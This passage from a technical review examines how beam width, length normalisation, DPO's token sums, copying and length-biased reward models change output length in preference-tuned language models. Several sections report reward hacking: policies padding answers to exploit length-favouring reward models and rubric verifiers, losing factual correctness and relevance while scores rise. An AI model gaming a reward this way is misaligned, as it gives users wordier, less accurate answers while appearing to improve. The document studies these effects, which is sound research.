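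Repetition also increased as the source text shrank. For a sentence about a child born in New Delhi, a beam size of 4 with 10% of the source produced "a child" eight times in a row. Wider beams produced less repetition, and Riley and Chiang suspect this is simply because their outputs were shorter.

They also drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. These had almost exactly the right average length and no excess repetition, even with very little source text. The models had learned roughly how long sentences should be, and the distortions came from searching for the most probable output.

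One set of probabilities can produce all of these results, even in a model that ignores context. Suppose that at every position the end token has probability 0.05, "the" has 0.06, and every other word has less. Greedy decoding writes "the" until it reaches the length limit. The most probable complete output is empty, with probability 0.05, because the probability of any other output is 0.05 multiplied by further probabilities below one. Random samples average 19 words. Riley and Chiang suggest that their models may behave similarly because they are still not sensitive enough to context.

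Their models were small and wrote single sentences, so the results may not carry over directly to large language models. But Riley and Chiang note that the pattern also appears in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022), where beam sizes of 5 and 10 produced overly short stories and greedy decoding produced stories that were far too long.

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base LLaMA model. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on full answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Fine-tuning reduced the bias towards short outputs but did not remove it, and Guanaco's most probable output was often a piece of the prompt.

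### The summarisers that went the other way

On this evidence, wider beams should have shortened the preference-tuned summaries. The PPO model's summaries did get shorter at two beams, but they grew with more beams. The DPO models' summaries also grew beyond five beams.

Models tuned on preferences with DPO or PPO still assign probabilities to tokens, so adding tokens to an output still cannot raise its likelihood. *Learning to Stop in Structured Prediction for Neural Machine Translation* (Ma, Zheng and Huang, 2019) describes translation models that naturally favour longer outputs, but those models rank outputs by raw scores instead of probabilities.

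Tuning could still weaken the brevity bias by changing the probability of the end token. Shi, Xiao and Knight cite earlier work in which training translation models to maximise their expected BLEU score eliminated the length problem. Google researchers found that length normalisation helped less after reinforcement learning. Neither result explains why outputs would become much too long.

At 20 beams, the syringe summary continued past a reasonable 62-word summary and copied the post. Under plain log-probability, stopping after those 62 words would have scored higher unless the end token there was less probable than the entire copied passage. Either tuning had made stopping that improbable, the search had already dropped the shorter summary, or the decoder used a length-corrected score.

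## Why a wider beam can lengthen outputs instead

Four mechanisms could make a wider beam return longer outputs. Each extra token may raise the learned reward by more than it lowers the reference log-probability. Preference tuning may make the end token improbable after short answers. A wide beam may reach copies of the prompt, whose tokens are very probable after an improbable start. The decoder may also divide scores by length, which helps long outputs from any model. Copying and length normalisation can lengthen outputs without preference tuning, so extra length from either would not be a symptom of over-optimisation.

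The shortening that Riley and Chiang measured does not count against these four explanations, because none of them could apply in their experiment. They used models without preference tuning, removed sentence pairs with identical source and translation from the data, and decoded without length normalisation.

### A reward that rises with length

If likelihood search ranks finished outputs by learned reward plus β times reference log-probability, each extra token has a price. Suppose that one more token raises an output's reward by s and has a surprisal of h nats under the reference model, which finds stopping equally likely at either point. The ranking score then changes by

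s − βh

The longer output ranks higher when s is greater than βh, or in other words when β is below s/h.

Suppose s is 0.1 and h is 1.5 (invented numbers). The threshold is then β = 0.067. At β = 0.05, each token adds 0.025 to the score, so 40 extra tokens add 1.0. At β = 0.1, each token subtracts 0.05, so 40 extra tokens subtract 2.0. If this mechanism causes the lengthening, outputs from models trained with a lower β should lengthen more as the beam widens.

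A longer finished output can be more probable than a shorter one, even though adding a token never raises an output's log-probability. The shorter output includes an end token at an earlier position, and if that token was improbable enough there, the longer output has the higher total. In a model tuned with DPO or PPO, a reward for length therefore acts through the probability of the end token.

Such a reward must also level off eventually. If every extra token kept adding more to the score than it subtracted, each longer output would be more probable than the last, and the probabilities could not sum to one. A decoder that adds scores from a separate reward model has no such limit, because those scores do not have to form a probability distribution.

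### Endings that come too late

Suppose a tuned model has written a complete summary and gives the end token a probability of 0.001. Stopping there has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Ten more tokens averaging 0.5 nats each, followed by an end token with probability 0.5, have a total surprisal of 5.7 nats, so the longer summary is more probable. If the end token's probability at the earlier position were 0.3 instead, stopping there would have a surprisal of only 1.2 nats, and the shorter summary would be more probable.

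A mild preference for longer answers could lower the end token's probability that far. At β = 0.1, a drop from 0.3 to 0.001 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.57. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the higher-reward answer 64% of the time when two answers differ by this much.

A wider beam that ranks outputs by plain log-probability can return a longer output than greedy decoding only by finding text that differs from the greedy output before its end. Greedy decoding stops when the end token is the most probable next token. Any other token at that position is at most as probable, and later tokens cannot raise the total, so no continuation of the greedy output can have a higher log-probability. Late endings alone therefore do not explain why length depends on beam width.

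### How DPO depends on the number of tokens

Part of the tendency towards late endings may come from DPO's training formula. DPO compares the implicit rewards of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the difference between them is the margin. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the margin as two sums over tokens:

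margin = β × (sum of log [π/π₀] over the preferred answer's tokens) − β × (sum of log [π/π₀] over the rejected answer's tokens)

A longer answer contributes more terms to the sum of log-ratios. Suppose every token in both answers has a log-ratio of 0.1, so neither answer is better token for token, and β is 0.1. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the margin is 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1.0. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is −1.0. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and underestimates that of short ones, which trains the model to be verbose.

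Their account of the training updates is incomplete. DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−margin), which is 0.27 for a margin of 1.0 and 0.73 for a margin of −1.0. This factor gives more influence to the pair with the short preferred answer. Any push towards length therefore has to come from the other part of the update, which sums contributions from every token and so tends to be larger for long answers.

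Whether the summed implicit reward rises or falls with length also depends on how the outputs are drawn. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for outputs drawn from the reference model, the average implicit reward is −β × KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive, so longer outputs tend to have a lower total. For outputs drawn from the tuned model, the average is β × KL(π ‖ π₀), which is never negative, so the total tends to rise with length. Beam search does not sample randomly from either model, so the direction of the effect on its outputs has to be measured.

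*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument, based on how strongly the DPO loss responds to a small change in each answer's probability. The response for the preferred answer y₁ is π(y₂ | x)/π(y₁ | x) times the response for the rejected answer y₂. Long answers have low probabilities, so this factor is large when the preferred answer is the longer one, and training mainly makes that answer more probable. When the rejected answer is longer, training mainly makes it less probable, which does not necessarily make short answers more likely.

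This argument depends on measuring changes in raw probability. If changes are measured in log-probability instead, the loss responds equally strongly to both answers, in opposite directions. The mathematics therefore does not determine how much verbosity the formula causes.

Lu and colleagues developed a variant of DPO called SamPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer and sums only over those. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2, on about 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. With DPO, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 40.6. With SamPO on the same pairs, it stayed at 49.7. Since only the training formula differed, the unequal token counts probably caused the drop.

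Liu and colleagues kept the whole answer but reduced the influence of tokens beyond the shorter answer's length. Their method, LD-DPO, gives these tokens a weight α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. Across three families of models, the outputs were 10 to 40% shorter than with DPO. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) adopts the same method for reasoning models.

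The effect of SamPO on length varied much more. Lu and colleagues report these average output lengths in tokens:

| Model and test | Before DPO | After DPO | After SamPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2 13B, general instructions | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct, general instructions | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | not given | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR summaries | not given | 54 | 70 |

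DPO lengthened Tulu2's outputs by 110 tokens, and equalising the token counts removed 33 of them. The rest presumably had other causes, such as a preference for longer answers in the data. DPO did not lengthen the outputs of the Llama model, which had already been through extensive preference tuning.

The summaries matter most here because Rafailov and colleagues used the same base model and dataset in their beam-search experiment. SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's and won more often against those of the model before preference tuning (66% compared with 61%). This gives little support to the idea that DPO's token sums lengthened the wide-beam summaries. Both papers also compare training methods rather than beam widths, so they help explain why a tuned model writes more at a given width, but not why it would write still more at a larger one.

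### Copies that only a wide beam reaches

Copying depends more directly on beam width. Once a model starts copying a passage from its prompt, each next token is nearly certain, so the first token is the only serious obstacle to copying.

In an invented example, the opening token of a copy has a probability of 0.05, the next 100 tokens have a probability of 0.98 each, and the end token has a probability of 0.5. The whole copy has a log-probability of −5.7 nats. A fresh summary of 30 tokens, averaging −1.2 nats per token, has a log-probability of about −37 nats including its end token. The copy is more than three times as long and roughly 30 trillion times as probable.

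| Tokens so far | Copy (nats) | Fresh summary (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −3.6 |
| 10 | −3.2 | −12.0 |
| 30 | −3.6 | −36.0 |

The copy scores lower than the other candidates for the first two tokens and higher from the third. A narrow beam drops it at the start because higher-scoring openings fill the beam, while a wide beam keeps it long enough to overtake them. The copy also meets the condition for beating a greedy output, because it differs from that output from the first token onward.

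Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that translation models copied the source sentence more often as the beam widened. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in their main training sets had a near-copy of the source sentence in place of a translation. They counted a pair as a copy if the shared words made up at least half of all the different words in the two sentences. The English–French model produced copies for 2.6% of sentences with a beam width of 1, 2.9% with 5, 3.2% with 10 and 3.5% with 20.

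To test whether copies caused the harm from wide beams, Ott and colleagues took a small English–German dataset with no copies and replaced randomly chosen translations with their source sentences. Replacing 1% of the translations lowered the BLEU score at a beam width of 20 by 3.3 points. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every width they tried except greedy decoding.

They also found that the English–French model gave the first copied token a low probability that matched the share of copies in its training data, but after three copied tokens it continued the copy almost deterministically. When the researchers filtered the training data or discarded candidates that overlapped heavily with the source, most of the damage from wide beams disappeared.

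Even a perfectly trained model could favour copies, as with Yoshida and colleagues' bad abstracts. If 2% of the training examples are copies, a copy has a surprisal of about 3.9 nats, compared with 12 nats for the 30-token German–English translation in the previous section.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) separates the decoder's part in this from the model's. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search returned copies around 50% of the time. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many outputs and picks the one most similar to the others, kept the figure below 10%. Both methods used the same model, so much of the excess comes from searching for the single most probable output.

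In translation, a copy of the source is about as long as the correct output, so copying ruins quality without changing length much. A Reddit post is several times as long as its summary, so a summariser that copies the post would produce much longer outputs, as happened in the 20-beam syringe summary.

Copying can also limit the learned reward of a long output. A token's implicit reward is β times the difference between its surprisal under the reference model and its surprisal under the tuned model. Surprisal is never negative, so the implicit reward is at most β times the reference surprisal. If the invented copy has the same total surprisal of 5.7 nats under the reference model, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 cannot exceed 0.57. The limit for the fresh summary is about 3.7.

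Predictable text can therefore receive little implicit reward, and a copy outscores other candidates mostly because its reference log-probability is high. The exception would be a copy that the reference model was very unlikely to start and that preference tuning made much more likely. Comparing the opening token's probability under both models would show whether this had happened.

### Scores divided by length

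If the decoder divides each output's log-probability by its length, adding any token with a surprisal below the output's current average improves the score. An output can therefore score higher just by ending with predictable text.

The syringe summary shows how much this could matter. Its 62 acceptable words are roughly 80 tokens, and the 138 or so words after them are roughly 180. The probabilities below are invented. The summary has an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token, and the end token after it has a probability of 0.5. The copy's opening has a probability of 0.05, and each copied token has a probability of 0.98. The copy breaks off mid-sentence, so it has no end token.

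| Candidate | Tokens | Total surprisal | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, then end token | 81 | 40.7 | 0.50 |
| Summary, then copied passage | 261 | 46.6 | 0.18 |

The short summary scores 5.9 nats higher than the version with the copied passage under plain log-probability, but much lower under length normalisation, even though the model would have stopped at the right place half the time.

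Under plain log-probability, the search could have returned the copied passage only if stopping was less probable than the whole passage or if the search had already dropped the short summary. The first case requires an end-token probability below about 0.0013 with these numbers. In the second, an ordinary beam search could have dropped the summary and kept the copy only if the end token was no more probable than the copy's first token, because both candidates extend the same 62 words. The same model's single-beam summaries of the three printed posts stopped after 32 to 39 words, which suggests that its end token was not usually so improbable after a complete summary. Length normalisation explains this sample with less extreme probabilities, but one sample is not enough to confirm that explanation.

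Length normalisation can also make output length depend on beam width. At each step, all partial outputs contain the same number of tokens, so dividing their scores by length does not change their order. It can affect the ranking only when the decoder compares finished outputs of different lengths. A wider beam can keep extending partial outputs after the most natural ones have finished, so the final comparison includes more long candidates.

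The stopping rule can strengthen this effect. Hugging Face's manual describes three options for its software library: stopping once the search has as many finished candidates as beams, stopping when a rule of thumb suggests that better candidates are very unlikely (the default), or continuing until no better candidate is possible. Under the first option, a search with 20 beams has to collect 20 finished candidates, and the later ones are often longer.

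Even so, length normalisation does not always make outputs far too long. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English experiment, normalised translations were only 2% too long at a beam width of 1,000. A translation model has few sensible ways to continue once it has translated the whole source sentence, whereas a summariser with a long post in its prompt can add much more text that is predictable from that post.

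Whether Rafailov and colleagues used length normalisation is unknown, because their paper does not report a length penalty. Several details suggest that they used Hugging Face's library:

- The instructions for the DPO code that Rafailov and colleagues released say that it works with any Hugging Face model of the relevant type.
- The reported temperature of 1.0 and limit of 50 tokens are the defaults in version 4.38 of the library.
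- The researchers describe beam search as a one-line change, and in this library a single setting controls the number of beams.

That version also sets the length penalty to 1.0 by default, so anyone who changed only the number of beams would have switched on length normalisation without choosing to. Hugging Face's manual for version 5 describes the same rule but no longer states the default. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, also lists a default length penalty of 1.0 for beam search.

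None of this proves which setting the experiment used. The released instructions contain no mention of beam search or a length penalty, and they accompany the original DPO paper, not the later experiment. Length normalisation is therefore a possible confound, and a serious one because it could produce long outputs even if the learned reward had no errors.

The experiment's sampling settings raise a further doubt. Hugging Face's library can combine beam search with random sampling, which draws candidates at random instead of always keeping the best. If the experiment used this mode, a wider beam was not simply a more thorough search for likely outputs, and the decoder could have dropped a better short candidate by chance.

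### Tests that would separate the explanations

Most of the necessary tests require only the existing models and more decoding. Each explanation, acting alone, predicts a different set of results:

| Explanation | Reference model with the same beams | Tuned model without normalisation | Implicit reward as the beam widens | Copying as the beam widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises with length | No lengthening | Still lengthens | Rises | No particular change |
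| Late endings | No lengthening | Still lengthens | Rises, mainly at the end token | No particular change |
| Copying | Lengthens | Still lengthens | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Length normalisation | Lengthens | Stops lengthening | No fixed direction | May rise |

The most useful comparison would run the reference model and the tuned model at every beam width, each with and without length normalisation. In Hugging Face's library, a length penalty of 0 turns normalisation off. All four combinations matter because tuning and normalisation can reinforce each other. For example, tuning might make endings slightly less likely, and normalisation might turn that small change into a large increase in length. Lengthening would then be strong only in the tuned model with normalisation on, and testing either factor alone would miss the interaction.

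Researchers could record the implicit reward and the reference log-probability of each selected summary separately, which would show which of the two scores the search improved. They could also break both scores down by token. If the extra length came from delaying the end token, the short candidates should lose most of their implicit reward at that token rather than in the body of the text.

To test directly whether tuning makes a model end its summaries late, researchers could take ordinary summaries and compare the end token's probability under the tuned and reference models at each sentence boundary. This would show whether tuning changed that probability, but not whether people's preferences caused the change, because a DPO model's implicit reward includes any change from the reference model's probabilities, even side effects of training. To separate preferences from side effects, researchers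 could train a separate reward model on the same preference data and check whether its scores also rise with length.

Ott and colleagues' overlap measure of copying suits whole sentences, but a good summary shares many words with its post, and a copied passage may follow a good summary. A better measure would be the share of each output made up of long runs of words copied from the post. Researchers could then remove the summaries with the most copying and see whether length and win rate still change with beam width.

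## Reward models that favour length, and what selection by them does

If wide beams lengthen summaries by exploiting the learned reward, that reward must increase with length or with something correlated with length. Scores from many reward models of the early 2020s rose steeply with length, although the preference data used to train them only slightly favoured longer answers.

### From a slight tilt in the data to a strong bias

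In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 examples of human judgements on answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes in each pair counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies with no human labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for unhelpful output, for example.

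The researchers trained a reward model on each set. To measure its length bias, they calculated the correlation between length and reward across eight answers to each prompt, then averaged it over prompts. They repeated both steps with balanced data, discarding pairs until preferred answers were shorter by a given amount as often as they were longer by that amount.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
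| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

A 55.7% preference for longer answers in the data can produce a correlation of 0.72 because the correlation also depends on what else the reward model has learned. A model that scored answers by length alone would have a correlation of 1, even if the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. The WebGPT reward model beat that rule by less than six percentage points, and without the preference for length in the data it did little better than chance.

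Length is also easy for a reward model to learn because it is visible in any answer, whereas judging correctness takes knowledge of the subject. Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs this margin stayed close to zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. In most pairs with a large positive margin, the preferred answer was the longer one. Where the margin was large and negative, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher. A small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred thus seems to have had a large influence on the scores. This may be why balancing failed on RLCD, since equal numbers of pairs with long and short preferred answers need not be equally easy to learn from.

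### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues next used these reward models to train language models with 7 billion parameters with PPO. Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" tests how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting outputs into 20-token length bands and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because outputs from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so training had less room to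 raise the reward by adding words.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is 1 at a target length L and falls on either side. L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simpler method, used for comparison, was to sample eight answers from the starting model, without further training, and keep the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

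| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward matched the learned one to within 2 points on every dataset, which is about the margin of error for 500 comparisons. The judges' length bias cannot fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer than the average output of length-only PPO but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, outputs on WebGPT and RLCD were longer and did worse.

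Some of the length in the WebGPT column may have been wasted. Training on the learned reward produced answers nearly twice as long as those from training on the length formula, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Reward models and rubrics in 2026

The developers of newer reward models knew about this bias towards length and selected training data to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, to see how well this had worked. They used school mathematics problems, whose answers can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they prepared a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a wordy version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one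 equally often whether the correct answer was the short version or the wordy one.

All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. DeBERTa could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, yet usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models sometimes did the opposite, ranking a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because the effort to remove length bias had gone too far.

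On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, all five models still tended to score longer answers higher. The rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. But these figures pool answers to different prompts. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so part of a pooled correlation may come from prompts that happen to have both long answers and high scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length had an average absolute value of only 0.10. The comparable figures in 2023 were 0.55 to 0.72. The earlier candidates came from different models and tasks, but length bias in reward models appears to be much weaker than it was.

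A reward that was never trained on comparisons can also favour length. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. Another language model, the verifier, checks the answer against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. With a weak verifier, answers became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science. With a strong verifier, they became 2.8 times as long in medicine and 1.6 times as long in science.

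The researchers then asked three leading models to compare the medical answers from the strong-verifier run with those of the untrained model. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the second group's ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
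|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The second group's instructions included a conciseness score and a warning against long answers with several errors, which probably made the overall decline larger. These instructions do not account for the fall in factual correctness.

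Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or the absence of something carried 8.6%. An extra sentence can therefore gain credit and seldom loses any. As training went on, answers that met more of the presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but the correctness and absence criteria had no relationship with length. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and they have not yet tested what happens if the weights change.

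Some of the added length may have been useful. The same strong-verifier run raised the model's score from 0.21 to 0.32 on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. Most of HealthBench's criteria also require content to be present, though the majority is smaller.

### How much length best-of-n adds

Best-of-n selection is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of a length bias in advance. Suppose the rewards and lengths of outputs for one prompt roughly follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and length has a standard deviation of σ tokens. An output whose reward is z standard deviations above the mean is then, on average, ρσz tokens longer than the mean length.

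Best-of-n returns the output with the highest reward. Its reward lies mₙ standard deviations above average, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives

expected change in length = ρ × σ × mₙ

With a standard deviation of 60 tokens, the formula gives these changes:

| n | mₙ | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | +6 | +25 | +44 |
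| 16 | 1.77 | +11 | +42 | +76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +15 | +60 | +108 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +19 | +78 | +140 |

The outer columns use the average correlation from 2026 and the WebGPT correlation from 2023. Length grows slowly in every column because mₙ rises roughly with the square root of log n. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds no more length than going from 4 to 16. If ρ is negative, as it would be for a reward model that penalises wordiness, outputs get shorter by the same amounts.

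The formula doesn't measure quality, since ρ can be positive because longer answers really are better. ρ must also be the correlation within a prompt, not one pooled across prompts. The formula will fail far from the average, where lengths reach a cap or the reward stops rising with length.

The results of Singhal and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can increase length far more than best-of-n selection does. Picking the longest of eight samples is best-of-8 with a reward perfectly correlated with length (ρ = 1), and on WebGPT it added 41 tokens. Since m₈ is 1.42, the standard deviation of length was about 29 tokens. Best-of-8 with the learned reward, at ρ = 0.72, should therefore add about 30 tokens, but PPO added 130. Best-of-n would need billions of samples to match that increase, if the normal approximation held that far out. Best-of-n can only choose among outputs that the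 starting model already writes, while PPO repeatedly changes the model's probabilities until it regularly writes at lengths it almost never reached before.

The formula gives only a rough estimate for beam search, because the candidates share their opening tokens and are not random draws. By that estimate, going from n = 5 to n = 20 with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 60 would add 17 tokens. A moderate length bias acting on ordinary outputs would lengthen most summaries a little. But of the three summaries that Rafailov and colleagues printed, one grew by 145 words while the other two hardly changed. This looks more like a search that has reached a different kind of output.

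### When more candidates make the choice worse

Selecting by a noisy score causes a further problem even if the score has no length bias. The top candidate ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of noise in the score, and the noise matters more as the pool grows. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* develops this into a theory of how wide a beam should be.

The theory concerns searches over reasoning steps, where each candidate is a whole step instead of a token. A pool of n candidates contains one correct step and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct step is better by a quality gap Δ, and every score includes random noise with standard deviation σ (here of the scores, not of length). The correct step gets one draw of noise, so on average its score equals its quality. The best-scoring wrong step benefits from the largest of n − 1 draws, which for large n inflates its score by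 about

σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

Once this overestimate exceeds Δ, the best-scoring wrong step is expected to outscore the correct one. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is 2 candidates if the gap equals the noise, 8 if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise. A slightly better scorer therefore supports a much wider search. In the experiments, k beams each proposed k next steps, so a pool of 16 candidates corresponds to a beam width of 4.

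The researchers tested this on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. They ranked candidates either by perplexity, which amounts to likelihood with full length normalisation, or by the score of a process reward model (the separate model that grades each reasoning step). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
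| Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, process reward | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, process reward | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, process reward | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The contrast between the scores is clear, but the declines under perplexity are less certain because the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The experiment measured accuracy, not length, and it stopped at width 4 without reaching a point where the process reward did harm.

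The theory fits this pattern, but it keeps the number of correct candidates at one while the number of wrong ones grows. In real sampling, each new candidate has some chance of being correct, so both groups grow together. If the noise is equally large in both groups and correct candidates are better on average, a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. A larger pool raises the top score, so under these assumptions accuracy can only improve. More candidates do harm only if the score has some flaw besides this noise.

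Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, identify what that could be. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The maximum of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. With few candidates, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the larger spread wins, however far behind its mean is. For normally distributed scores, this gives four patterns:

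| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

The second row has the familiar shape of over-optimisation. Its turning point lies at roughly

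n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers lead by 1 on average and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, the turning point is at about 7 candidates. If their spread is 1.25, it is at about 3,000. A reward model that works well with 4 candidates could therefore start to do harm beyond about 7, or only beyond about 3,000, depending on a property that ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. Yano and colleagues report that synthetic data and real reward model scores behave as the theory predicts.

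Length bias can give wrong answers a larger spread of scores than correct ones. In an invented example, a reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every token. Correct and wrong answers have the same average length, but the standard deviation is 30 tokens for correct answers and 100 for wrong ones, because some wrong answers ramble and others give up early. If all other differences in score have a spread of 1 in both groups, the total spread is √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.04 for correct answers and √(1 + 1²) = 1.41 for wrong ones. If correct answers also score 1 higher on average, the turning point is at about 38 candidates.

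If the reward model instead subtracts 0.01 per token, the spreads and the turning point stay the same, because the length effect is squared. Accuracy falls in the same way, but the wrong answers that win are unusually short instead of unusually long.

### Over-optimisation that shortens outputs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the same reinforcement-learning method to two summarisation tasks with different rewards. The first reward came from preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, in the TL;DR dataset that Rafailov and colleagues also used, and training on it doubled the length of the summaries. The second came from a model that checks whether a summary follows from its source document, and training on it quickly made the summaries shorter and removed numbers from them.

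A factuality reward favours brevity because each added claim is another chance to fail the check. If each claim in a summary has a 90% chance of passing, a summary with five claims passes only 59% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues identified this and the other shifts by inspecting outputs, so the case for calling the short summaries over-optimised rests more on their lost detail than on a measured fall in a gold reward.

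They had hoped that combining several reward models would prevent such exploitation. Each of their ensembles averaged or otherwise combined the scores of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. This generally helped. In best-of-n selection on TL;DR, the average win rate against the starting model was 85.3% with a single reward model and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. But the ensemble did not prevent the change in length on either task, because all five members had the same bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the tuned model converges on whatever the members favour on average, including their shared mistakes.

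During training on TL;DR, the longest sequence of characters shared by a summary and its post also doubled in length, although the preference data favoured copying only slightly. A likelihood search can produce copying without any preference tuning, as it does with translation models. But a reward learned from TL;DR evidently favours copied text too, so the copied passage in the 20-beam syringe summary does not rule out an exploited reward. This makes it more important to measure the implicit reward, which has not been done.

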